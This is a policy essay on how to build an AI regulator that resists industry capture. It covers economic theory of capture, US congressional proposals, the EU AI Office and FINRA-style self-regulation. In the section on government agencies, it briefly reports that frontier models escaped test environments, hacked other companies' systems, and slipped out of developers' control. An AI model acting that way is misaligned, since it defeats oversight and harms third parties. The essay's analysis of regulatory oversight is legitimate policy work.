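# How to design an AI regulator that resists capture, rewards its staff for good decisions and can survive politically

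## What capture is and why regulators drift towards the firms they oversee

A regulator is a body with legal authority to make the firms in an industry follow rules. Most are government agencies, though in some industries private bodies do part of the work under government supervision. Regulators everywhere have much the same basic powers. They write rules that bind every firm and grant the licences firms need to operate or sell products. They also inspect firms through site visits, tests and demands for documents, and impose sanctions ranging from fines to closure.

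In 2026 governments are deciding who should regulate frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. One proposal is a government agency that can block a model. Another is a single industry-funded body supervised by a government agency. Under a third, government would license several private regulators, which would compete for the developers' business. The fourth is to create no new regulator. The powers under discussion have changed little since *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting duties that let officials see what developers are doing, and enforcement through either sanctions or a requirement for a licence to deploy a model and perhaps to develop one.

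Firms have reasons to try to influence whoever regulates them. Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from the regulated industry's influence. In one form, the rules are too weak or officials fail to enforce them. In the other, the rules are strict in a way that suits established firms, because newcomers cannot afford to comply or cannot get a licence. People who accuse a regulator of capture often have only one form in mind, but stricter rules may fix the first and worsen the second.

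### Concentrated gains, dispersed costs

The best-known account of why capture happens is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler's main example was the American quota on imported oil, which by his figures cost consumers 5 billion dollars a year or more, or about 25 dollars a head in a country of some 200 million people. That was too little to make it worth a consumer's time to study oil policy, let alone organise a campaign. The oil companies had billions at stake and were few enough to act together, so they organised to protect their interests.

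Elections do not correct this, in Stigler's view, because a vote covers every issue at once. A politician who denies favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies and gains little from voters, who hardly notice the small sum each favour costs them. Stigler also explained why industries so often ask for regulation instead of money. Refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracted, whereas a quota or licence keeps newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to American air travel when Stigler wrote, had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

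Stigler's statistics only partly supported his thesis. He found that states in the early 1930s set looser weight limits on lorries where farmers owned many of them and where railways faced less competition from lorries because they hauled freight over long distances. Together with road quality, these factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel lorries and a quarter for six-wheel ones. When he tried to predict the year states began to license eleven occupations, more than half of his coefficients were statistically insignificant, and he called the results "not robust".

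Stigler held that one should infer a regulation's purpose by looking at who gains from it. But every regulation moves money from someone to someone else, so a search for winners always succeeds, as the economist Roger Noll objected in 1989. It is therefore hard to see what evidence could ever show, by Stigler's method, that a regulator had not been captured.

### Why a policy the industry likes is not proof

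Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly, as occurring when regulation is repeatedly turned from the public interest towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry sought the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

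A decision that benefits regulated firms is not always evidence of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. This protected existing stations from new competitors, and later writers treated it as a textbook case of capture. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer study found essentially no evidence for the charge. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision because it kept receivers cheap and existing broadcasts clear, so the stations had no need to capture the commission.

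Even a famous letter predicting capture does not show that it happened. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national regulator of the railways. He wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more it will take "the business and railroad view of things". Writers on capture have quoted the letter ever since, but as Carpenter and Moss observe, it proves only that one interested observer expected the commission to drift.

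Rules that serve the public can also favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman's reading of Stigler. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and big companies can afford it more easily than small innovators. The American bank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their compliance costs led many small banks to close or sell. An AI licence would very probably favour large developers to some extent. That would be a real drawback to weigh against the licence's benefits, but it would not show that the large developers had written the law.

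Carpenter and Moss concede that their insistence on intent will miss some real cases. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser test for AI, based partly on a 2006 review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó. The test requires a harmful outcome and industry influence that produced it, but no separate finding of intent. This is more useful for designing a regulator, because the aim is to prevent the outcome rather than to convict a company. Wei and colleagues also stress that regulators need some industry participation, above all for technical knowledge, so contact between officials and firms is not by itself evidence of capture.

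Both versions depend on knowing what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests defining it by the goals in statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works well for an agency that ignores its own law, but badly where the industry shaped the law, the case that most interested Stigler.

Capture also comes in degrees, and the right remedy depends on the degree. Suppose a safety rule brings benefits of 10 billion dollars at a cost of 6 billion. If industry influence wastes 3 billion of the benefit, the public is still 1 billion better off than with no rule, and Carpenter and Moss call the capture weak. If influence wastes 5 billion, the rule does net harm. The capture is then strong, and abolition or complete replacement becomes reasonable. They suspect that strong capture is rare, though their evidence comes mostly from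 case studies of American agencies. If they are right, finding some industry influence is usually a reason to repair a regulator rather than do without one.

### The legislature, the regulator and the firm

Stigler explained why firms want to influence officials but said less about what officials have to sell. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole answered that it is information. Their paper *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, final version 1991) sets out a three-level model, with Congress as the legislature, an agency that reports to it, and a firm with a monopoly.

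The firm is either efficient or inefficient, and it knows which. The agency investigates and, with a probability that depends on its budget, finds proof of whether the firm is efficient. Otherwise it learns nothing. The legislature sees only the agency's report, so the agency can hide proof by claiming that it found none, but it cannot forge proof.

A legislature that does not know whether a firm is efficient overpays, because it must offer terms on which an inefficient firm could survive. An efficient firm can accept those terms and keep the difference, so it wants the agency to stay silent about its efficiency, while an inefficient firm has nothing to hide. Laffont and Tirole note that firms seldom buy this silence with outright bribes. More often, a firm offers the prospect of a later job with it or its lawyers, builds personal friendships, holds back public criticism of the agency, or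 applies pressure through elected politicians it supports.

The same logic applies to safety. Suppose, as a simplified example, that an examiner finds a fault in a firm's product, and the firm gains B = 100 if the finding stays hidden. The firm would spend up to 100 to hide it. But a favour is worth less to the examiner than it costs the firm, because it carries legal risk, needs secrecy and may trouble the examiner's conscience. Let k = 0.4 be the share of the firm's spending that reaches the examiner as something of value. (In Laffont and Tirole's notation, a favour worth 1 to the examiner costs the firm 1 + λ, so k = 1/(1 + λ), and here λ = 1.5.) The firm's best offer is then worth kB = 40 to the examiner, so a reward for honest reporting has to exceed 40 to outweigh it.

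Now add a second examiner, beyond the firm's reach, who would expose the finding half of the time. Hiding it is worth only 50 to the firm on average, and the reward needed falls to 0.4 × 50 = 20. With q as the chance that someone else exposes the finding, the condition for honesty is:

reward for reporting > k × (1 − q) × B

A penalty also helps. If the first examiner would lose 20 if exposed, the expected loss is 10, and a reward just above 10 is enough.

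A designer can change every term in the condition, though each change has drawbacks. The most direct change is to raise the reward. Stigler reached the same conclusion when he wrote that a different commission would require paying commissioners "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". The example also shows how little pay can do alone. If a finding would hold back an AI model worth 1 billion dollars to its developer, the formula requires a reward of 400 million. That overstates the problem, since hardly any favour a firm could discreetly give is worth so much to an official. But the prospect of a few years at an AI company's salary would already outweigh any bonus that a civil service is likely to pay. The model also assumes that evidence can't be forged. Where examiners can exaggerate, rewarding them for finding faults will lead to false alarms.

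Making favours costly means lowering k, for example by limiting gifts or later employment. Laffont and Tirole warn that limits on employment have a drawback where managerial expertise is scarce, because the agency and the industry want to hire the same people.

More observers means a higher q. In *The Internal Organization of Government*, Tirole (1993) gives this as a reason to divide powers between branches of government and to use the press, independent judges and advocates for groups that would otherwise go unheard. In a companion paper, Laffont and Tirole study public hearings, where advocacy groups can challenge a regulator that has sided with the firm. Later theorists extended the argument to splitting one regulator into several, so that the firm has more people to win over. Moss and Carpenter add a reservation from the political scientist Nolan McCarty. In a very complex industry,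 the problem may be that officials do not understand what they are looking at, and dividing scarce expertise among several agencies leaves each more dependent on the firms.

Observers' motives also matter, because an observer is useful only if it gains when the finding becomes public. In one version of Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm wants to keep the legislature ignorant to protect its profits, and environmentalists want the same to hold down polluting production, so the two pressures add up.

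Laffont and Tirole emphasise the last lever, which is to lower the stakes, B. In their model the legislature protects itself by choosing terms under which less depends on the agency's report. Tirole sees the same motive behind much of bureaucracy, where governments regulate by fixed rules because they do not trust officials with discretion. No favour changes hands in the model's solution, but the public is still worse off than if capture were impossible, because policy is blunter and the public pays for the agency's rewards. The threat of capture can therefore do harm even where there is no bribery. For an AI regulator, the power to block a model outright raises B to its maximum, whereas graduated responses, such as requiring a fix or a delay, put less weight on any one finding. Fixed rules would lower B further, but they go out of date and waste what the examiners have learned.

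### Four tests for a regulator

The model assumes that the agency has a fixed chance of learning the truth and that the legislature is benevolent. Laffont and Tirole themselves call the second assumption an oversimplification, and Stigler would have criticized it more harshly. Relaxing both assumptions yields four tests for any proposed AI regulator.

The first test is knowledge, or whether the regulator can find out what the firms know about their products and the risks, because it can report only what it finds. The second is resistance to capture. This depends on the value of favours, the number of independent observers and the size of the stakes, but also on a slower process in which officials come to share the industry's outlook without receiving any favours. The third is internal incentives, or whether the regulator's own staff gain or lose when they decide well. The fourth is fit with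 those who hold power, because presidents, legislators, courts and the firms themselves can underfund, overrule or abolish a regulator that does well on the other three.

AI is a hard case because a few firms build the most capable models and employ many of the people with the expertise to judge them. With so few firms, each has a great deal at stake in a single decision, and they can organise easily. The technology also changes fast, and Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed. A regulator must therefore constantly update its rules and its staff's knowledge.

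## The case for a government agency that can block AI models

People who favour a government agency want public officials, rather than the developer, to have the final say on whether a frontier model goes into use. The idea was prominent in 2023, when OpenAI called for governments to license powerful models. Policymakers in Washington then grew wary of regulation, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around a milder duty for developers to write and publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit severe risks. By December 2026, members of Congress had revived the stronger idea with three proposals, each of which would let the government block a dangerous model.

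### Access, stopping power and accountability

When testing is voluntary, the developer decides which version of a model an outside tester sees, for how long, and what the tester may publish. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter to Senate leaders. They objected that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow, and accused developers of disclosing too little about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. Whether or not these accusations are true, a company can turn an outside tester away unless a law requires it to let the tester in and punishes it for refusing.

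The incidents also suggest that an agency should examine models well before release. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". An official who sees a model only just before its release would miss this kind of harm, because it happens while the company is still testing the model or using it in-house.

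A private body can withhold its approval, but if the developer goes ahead anyway, someone with public authority has to fine it or get a court order. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make the model work), anyone may have a copy, and no order can bring the copies back. Fines and lawsuits after the event are a reasonable response to harms a company can pay for, but not to a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed its assets. Someone has to be able to act before such a catastrophe happens.

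Supporters also argue that people who answer to voters should decide how much danger the public accepts, because that is a political choice. This is probably the weakest part of the case. As Stigler pointed out, a vote covers every issue at once, and few people will choose a president for the quality of AI inspections. Officials answer more directly to courts, congressional hearings and the rules on public comment, but a legislature could impose much the same duties on a private body. The power to compel is harder to replace, because a private regulator can have it only if the state delegates it and is ready to enforce it.

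### Sunstein's AI Regulatory Commission

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) outlines such an agency in sixteen tentative notes. Cass Sunstein is a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. His reference points are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress set up as an independent agency with several members and a chair, and the Environmental Protection Agency, which has a single head and belongs to the executive branch.

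He prefers the first pattern, with five members, because a group deliberates more and brings more perspectives to the top of the agency. A commission should also be somewhat harder to capture, because a firm would need three votes and an outvoted member can publish a dissent. But commissions are slower to act, so one that may have to stop a model within hours needs a rule about who can act before all five members have met.

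The commission would investigate, demand regular reports from AI companies, write binding rules and impose civil penalties. It would generally have to consider the costs and benefits of its rules. In certain cases it would have to consult the secretaries of defence and state and the director of the White House budget office, and it could exchange information with its counterparts abroad. It might also have to report on the risks within 90 days of its creation, perhaps in a classified and a public version. Preparing this report would quickly show the commission which companies resist handing over information.

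Sunstein wants the commission to have explicit authority to issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably with court review. He says it is "not clear" whether the commission should also license models, or whether AI companies should pay for it. With emergency orders alone, the commission could stop a dangerous model without having to license every model.

Sunstein would like the commission to be independent of the president, but he thinks Congress probably can't make it independent after recent Supreme Court rulings on the removal of agency heads. A president could instead publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. No court would enforce the promise, but Sunstein thinks it could still matter.

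### The SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three congressional proposals would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department. That choice is contested because the department also exists to promote American business. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would have given the work to the Energy Department and required it to start testing within 90 days, in some cases with classified methods. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a plan to create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligent systems.

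| Proposal | Who tests | Does a release need approval? | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy), discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | No general licence, but models must meet federal safety standards | A release that the Commerce Secretary finds unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Private organisations, independent of the developers | Yes | Any release without approval |
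| FRONTIER Act (Trahan), revised version | Private organisations, independent of the developers | No, and there are no binding federal safety standards | A dangerous model; in the July version, through emergency orders |

Hashim and colleagues rate SAFE the strongest of the three bills. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them, which addresses the gap that the summer's incidents exposed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that already evaluates advanced models, would carry out much of the bill. CAISI could make a company set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

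These powers would let officials slow a project or require more human control without banning a model, so less would depend on any single finding. Evaluators placed inside companies would learn far more than visitors do, but working alongside a developer's engineers every day may lead them to see risk as the engineers do.

SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and it would let states pass stronger laws. It is the only current version with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Maloy argues that developers should show they have done their homework before a system is widely used, and that someone outside should check it.

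MONITOR is the only full licensing scheme. In September, Senator Adam Schiff had already endorsed the suggestion of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could bind every company to accept them (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Under licensing, an idle or understaffed agency holds back every model, whereas an agency that relies on stop orders lets every model through. Licensing is therefore safer against neglect, but it gives developers a strong reason to press for quick approvals, and it is the kind of barrier that Stigler expected established firms to welcome.

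Because MONITOR relies on private testers, the officials who approve a release would work largely from other people's reports. This adds a level to the chain Laffont and Tirole described, putting the agency in the position the legislature held in their model. A developer can then gain by influencing either the tester or the official who reads the tester's report. SAFE avoids the extra level if the government can find enough testers.

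The Republican congressman Jay Obernolte worked with the Democrat Lori Trahan on the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which he introduced in July. Trahan has since revised it without his formal support. The July text covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and sorted their developers into tiers. Companies in the "very large" tier, those with more than 5 billion dollars in revenue and at least 10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have had to undergo outside assessment by a licensed organisation. Tiers of this kind spare newcomers much of the cost, so incumbents are less able to use the rules as a barrier.

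The official in charge could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computing power, so a dangerous model might eventually fall below the thresholds, and covering it would then require a new act of Congress.

Assessors had to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed the catastrophic risk that remained after the developer's efforts to reduce it. The text defined a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over 1 billion dollars of damage, for example through a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades control. Suppose a model has expected benefits of 20 billion dollars, and the only catastrophe it could cause would cost 1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2 per cent.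 A developer can support its estimate of benefits with sales forecasts, but nobody can reliably show whether a new model's risk is 1 per cent or 3 per cent, so whoever bears the burden of proof under such a test will usually lose.

The July version had stronger enforcement than this standard might suggest. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists civil penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation per day. The bill gave routine checking to private organisations, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the Commerce Secretary could still suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

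### Wills's case for supervision

An agency with these powers could work mainly by fixed rules or rely on the judgement of its staff. The legal scholar Peter Wills argues for judgement in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. He proposes supervision like that used for banks, in which officials can demand information and have wide discretion over what to require. A bank supervisor who finds weak controls can press for changes even if no rule describes that particular weakness.

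Wills argues that governments should use supervision only when no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, supervision can achieve it, and the objective matters more than the danger of giving public servants such discretion. He is cautious because supervisors hold real power, at times with little accountability, though they often use it well. He thinks frontier AI qualifies because no other approach can allow its benefits while keeping out its risks.

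The first condition is easiest to defend when the alternative is a detailed rulebook. A rule that fits this year's models may be pointless for next year's or may forbid something harmless, whereas an official who can ask new questions does not have to wait for new legislation. The condition is harder to defend when the alternative is a private regulator equally free to adapt, so Wills's argument succeeds only if private regulators would lack the power or independence to do the job.

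Anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely will not accept that the second condition is met. Discretion also raises the stakes of capture, which the legislature in Laffont and Tirole's model tried to lower. The two positions are compatible if the law adds other safeguards, such as a second reviewer or published reasons, but a legislature that adopts supervision without them takes on the risk of capture that the model describes.

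The third condition, that supervision can work, depends on whom the government can hire. SAFE comes closest to what Wills has in mind, with officials inside the companies and broad authority over how development proceeds.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union already has a body with many of these powers, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, rather than a separate agency. Under the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, the office oversees companies that make general-purpose models. Their duties began a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

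Developers in Europe do not need approval to release a model. Under the Act, they must notify the Commission when training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER text, and they normally take on extra duties to assess and reduce severe risks. The office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if needed. If there is serious concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

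A scientific panel of independent experts can send the office a formal alert about a model, and the office can then open an evaluation. This makes it harder for an official to overlook a problem deliberately, because the experts may already have reported it in writing.

The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff. Many of them run research programmes or promote the use of AI, so fewer are available to examine models. The office has had enforcement powers for only four months, so the designers of a new regulator can learn more from its legal design than from its results.

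### Delay, staffing and political control

Hashim and colleagues say SAFE's biggest problem is delay. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, long enough for developers to replace their best models several times. The July FRONTIER text set shorter deadlines. The first rules were due within 180 days, and developers had to publish their frameworks within a year. The EU took two years to get from law to enforcement.

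The emergency power that SAFE's supporters can cite covers only part of the gap, because a Secretary must first learn which model is dangerous. Until the evaluators are in place, the Secretary can learn this only from CAISI's existing work and whatever developers choose to disclose.

Private alternatives to a government agency would not start any sooner. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no independent private market for checking frontier developers exists yet. Government therefore has to supply the first checks. It could pass the work to approved private assessors if a healthy market develops, while keeping its authority to act.

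Staffing is a more serious difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint for federal oversight, warns that a requirement to pass government review would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out, and that CAISI would need people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. But the institute also says that, with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry of assessors.

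As a rough estimate, placing 20 government evaluators in each of five developers would cost 50 million dollars a year, at a generous 500,000 dollars per person. Five companies that only just met the July FRONTIER text's spending test for "very large" developers would together spend about 16.7 billion dollars a year on AI development, so the evaluators would cost about 0.3 per cent of that. The country can plainly afford them, but ordinary civil service pay is far below 500,000 dollars, and the developers can offer the same people that much or more. A bill that creates an agency without freeing it from normal pay scales would leave it short of the expertise on which the case for it depends.

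Some people who want a strong regulator worry about political control of it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the July text for letting the Commerce Secretary alone choose the under secretary who would run the system, although the president appoints and the Senate confirms every other under secretary in the department. Congress could fix this with a one-sentence change. The post attributes the flaw to a quirk of drafting, since an earlier version gave the work to a CAISI director, whom the Secretary would also have picked.

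Senate confirmation would not solve the larger problem that a politician with the power to block models can misuse it. He may block a model because its company has offended the president, or approve one because its company has pleased the president. Courts offer some protection against unfair blocking, because the blocked company will sue, but much less against unfair approval, because outsiders can seldom get a court to order an agency to act.

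Defenders of an agency therefore need checks that work when the Secretary prefers to do nothing. SAFE provides two, because its liability rules would let injured parties sue and its freedom for states would let legislatures pass their own laws without the Secretary's permission. Sunstein's five commissioners would add a third check if at least one were willing to dissent in public.

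## The case for one industry-funded body under government supervision

Supporters of a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) want the AI industry to fund a private body that would write and enforce binding rules for frontier developers under the supervision of a government agency. Unlike a government agency, the SRO could have a board that the president cannot dismiss, and could hire the engineers it needs without being limited by civil service pay scales. Congress has used this form for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing, as Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, but most people who propose it for AI have in mind the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

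### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit corporation. Its power comes from a federal law that requires almost every brokerage firm dealing with the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels has to leave the business. Fees from its more than 3,000 member firms pay for most of its work.

FINRA drafts its own rules, but most of them need the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. Approved rules have the force of law for FINRA's members.

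FINRA's examiners inspect firms' records and sales practices, and most of the cases they bring end in settlements. A firm that contests a charge goes before a hearing panel and can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can sanction it for failing to enforce the rules.

Public governors, who may have no material business relationship with a member firm, hold a narrow majority on the board, with 12 seats to the industry governors' 10. If the industry governors vote together, they need one public governor's vote to block a new rule with an 11–11 tie, and two for a majority.

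### FINRA's record

The best evidence for the model comes from comparing brokers with investment advisers, who manage clients' money and have no SRO. The SEC has to examine advisers itself, on a budget that Congress sets. In the *Study on Enhancing Investment Adviser Examinations* (2011), its staff reported examining about 9 per cent of registered advisers in the previous fiscal year. FINRA and the SEC together were then examining more than half of brokerage firms each year. The number of examinations doesn't measure their quality, but an agency that visits a firm once a decade will miss a great deal.

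The worst episode happened under FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which also owned the Nasdaq stock market. Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) found that they almost never used odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5. On 1,000 shares, the difference cost an investor at least 125 dollars. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had seen signs of the problem and failed to investigate them properly, and that the dealers had too much influence over it. The NASD agreed to spend 100 million dollars on better surveillance and to give at least half of its board seats to people outside the industry.

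FINRA's public majority is partly a response to the capture of its predecessor, the NASD. Two academics were able to expose the problem without the NASD's cooperation because Nasdaq's prices were public. Outsiders have no comparable data on unreleased AI models.

Outside governors did not make the examiners more alert. A special committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that at least five sources had warned the NASD between 2003 and 2005 that certificates of deposit sold by Allen Stanford's companies might be a fraud. Staff did not follow up effectively, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities and so within their authority. Stanford's scheme took in about 7 billion dollars and continued until 2009.

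FINRA's treatment of individual brokers is also mixed. It publishes their disciplinary records in a free database. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used these records to find that 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, and many who lost their jobs soon found others in the industry. Brokers could also ask FINRA's arbitrators to delete entries, and *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found that those who succeeded were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. The SEC approved tighter rules on deletion in 2023.

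The SEC's supervision of FINRA has also had gaps. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the SEC regularly reviewed some of FINRA's work, such as its examinations, but had done little or no oversight of its governance and executive pay. Steele (2026) concludes from financial regulation, in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, that self-regulatory organizations (SROs) can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's record fits that view. It has given the government far more examiners than Congress was willing to fund, but it has needed outsiders to catch problems its members preferred not to address.

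### Google, Hassabis and the White House

Thomas proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026, and developers soon had a reason to want one. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the interventions excessive.

That month Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Industry would pay for it, a federal agency would supervise it, and independent directors would share the board with industry representatives. FARO would pay market salaries and eventually set technical standards for models. Until then, outside auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework. Walker (2026), Google's president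 of global affairs, described these audits as voluntary.

Google's audit rules would protect developers. Auditors would work from predefined sets of documents, developers could respond to findings before the report became final, and only the FARO would receive the final report. A developer that had written itself a weak framework could pass the audit. It is reasonable to keep details that would help an attacker confidential, but keeping whole reports confidential removes the outside observers who make it risky to hide a fault. Tech Policy Press, in *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm*, adds that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

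Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own plan on 14 July. Developers would submit models to a standards body up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. A board of independent technical experts would review the models. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for deployment in the United States. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX all praised the plan. These companies would gain a regulator they had helped design, although their support does not show that the plan is bad.

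Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal. According to the story, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the new regulator would report to the SEC, and both Wall Street and Silicon Valley would have a larger part in setting safety standards. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear how the regulator would test models or who would fund it.

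A draft executive order calling for an AI self-regulatory organisation circulated inside the administration but had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September the administration instead announced a voluntary accord with leading AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* approves of the accord's safeguards, which include independent evaluators and oversight by company boards, but points out that the accord does not compel anyone to adopt them. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

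Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton may allow the industry to set up an SRO. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force that is putting the accord into practice, and he supervised FINRA as chairman of the SEC from 2017 to 2020. So far the task force has agreed on less than that. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that six companies will hire their own outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. No common body with binding rules oversees them.

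### Thomas's design

Thomas has worked out the details more fully than Google, Hassabis or the administration. At first, his plan would require every company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations to join. The supervising agency would later replace this threshold with a test of what models can do. He gives the agency this job because the threshold determines who bears the costs and who votes, so established members would be tempted to set it to suit themselves. Google would let either a government standards institute or the FARO itself write the replacement.

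Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote. Cloud companies could offer a closed foreign model to American customers only after the SRO had certified it. For models whose weights anyone can download, the supervisor would keep a register of versions that had passed publicly funded tests, and businesses could deploy only those. Thomas admits that none of this would stop a determined individual.

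Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Three is better, because with a margin of two, a single independent governor who sided with a united industry could produce a tie. Member companies would elect the industry governors together, so that no company was sure of a seat, though each founding company might need one at the start for political reasons. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

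A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each independent governor, who would then need the support of most of the industry governors and most of the sitting independents. The supervisor could veto the result. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but he also wants people skilled in adversarial oversight, whom he compares to activist investors. The industry governors could reject such people, and if they did so often enough, the empty seats would leave the independents without a majority. The law would therefore need a way to fill a seat after a deadlock. The first independents would have to come from the statute or a special selection committee.

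An SRO's members may write only the minimum rules the law demands. To address this, Thomas proposes combining a power from each of two existing supervisors. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which supervises the electricity industry's SRO, can order it to propose a standard on a given subject but cannot punish an inadequate response. The SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" an SRO's rules. The AI supervisor could request a rule by a legal deadline and impose its own if the SRO failed to produce an adequate one. It would have to give reasons, keep to subjects within the SRO's remit and face review in court.

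This threat works only if the supervisor is able and willing to write a competent rule. Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI's model-evaluation staff, because he thinks the SEC lacks the technical expertise and the facilities for classified work. With an SRO, the government therefore still needs to hire expert officials, but fewer of them. Thomas also accepts that the supervisor's attitude will follow the party in power, and an administration that dislikes regulation could let every deadline pass.

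The SRO would enforce its rules mainly through examinations, carried out by staff separate from those who design the tests. Examiners would audit how a developer chooses data, trains its models and monitors them after release. Every model, including those used only internally, would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment. Most disputes would end in an agreement to fix the problem, and the rest could go to the SRO's board, the supervisor and then a federal court. The SRO would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and leave suspensions and large fines to the supervisor.

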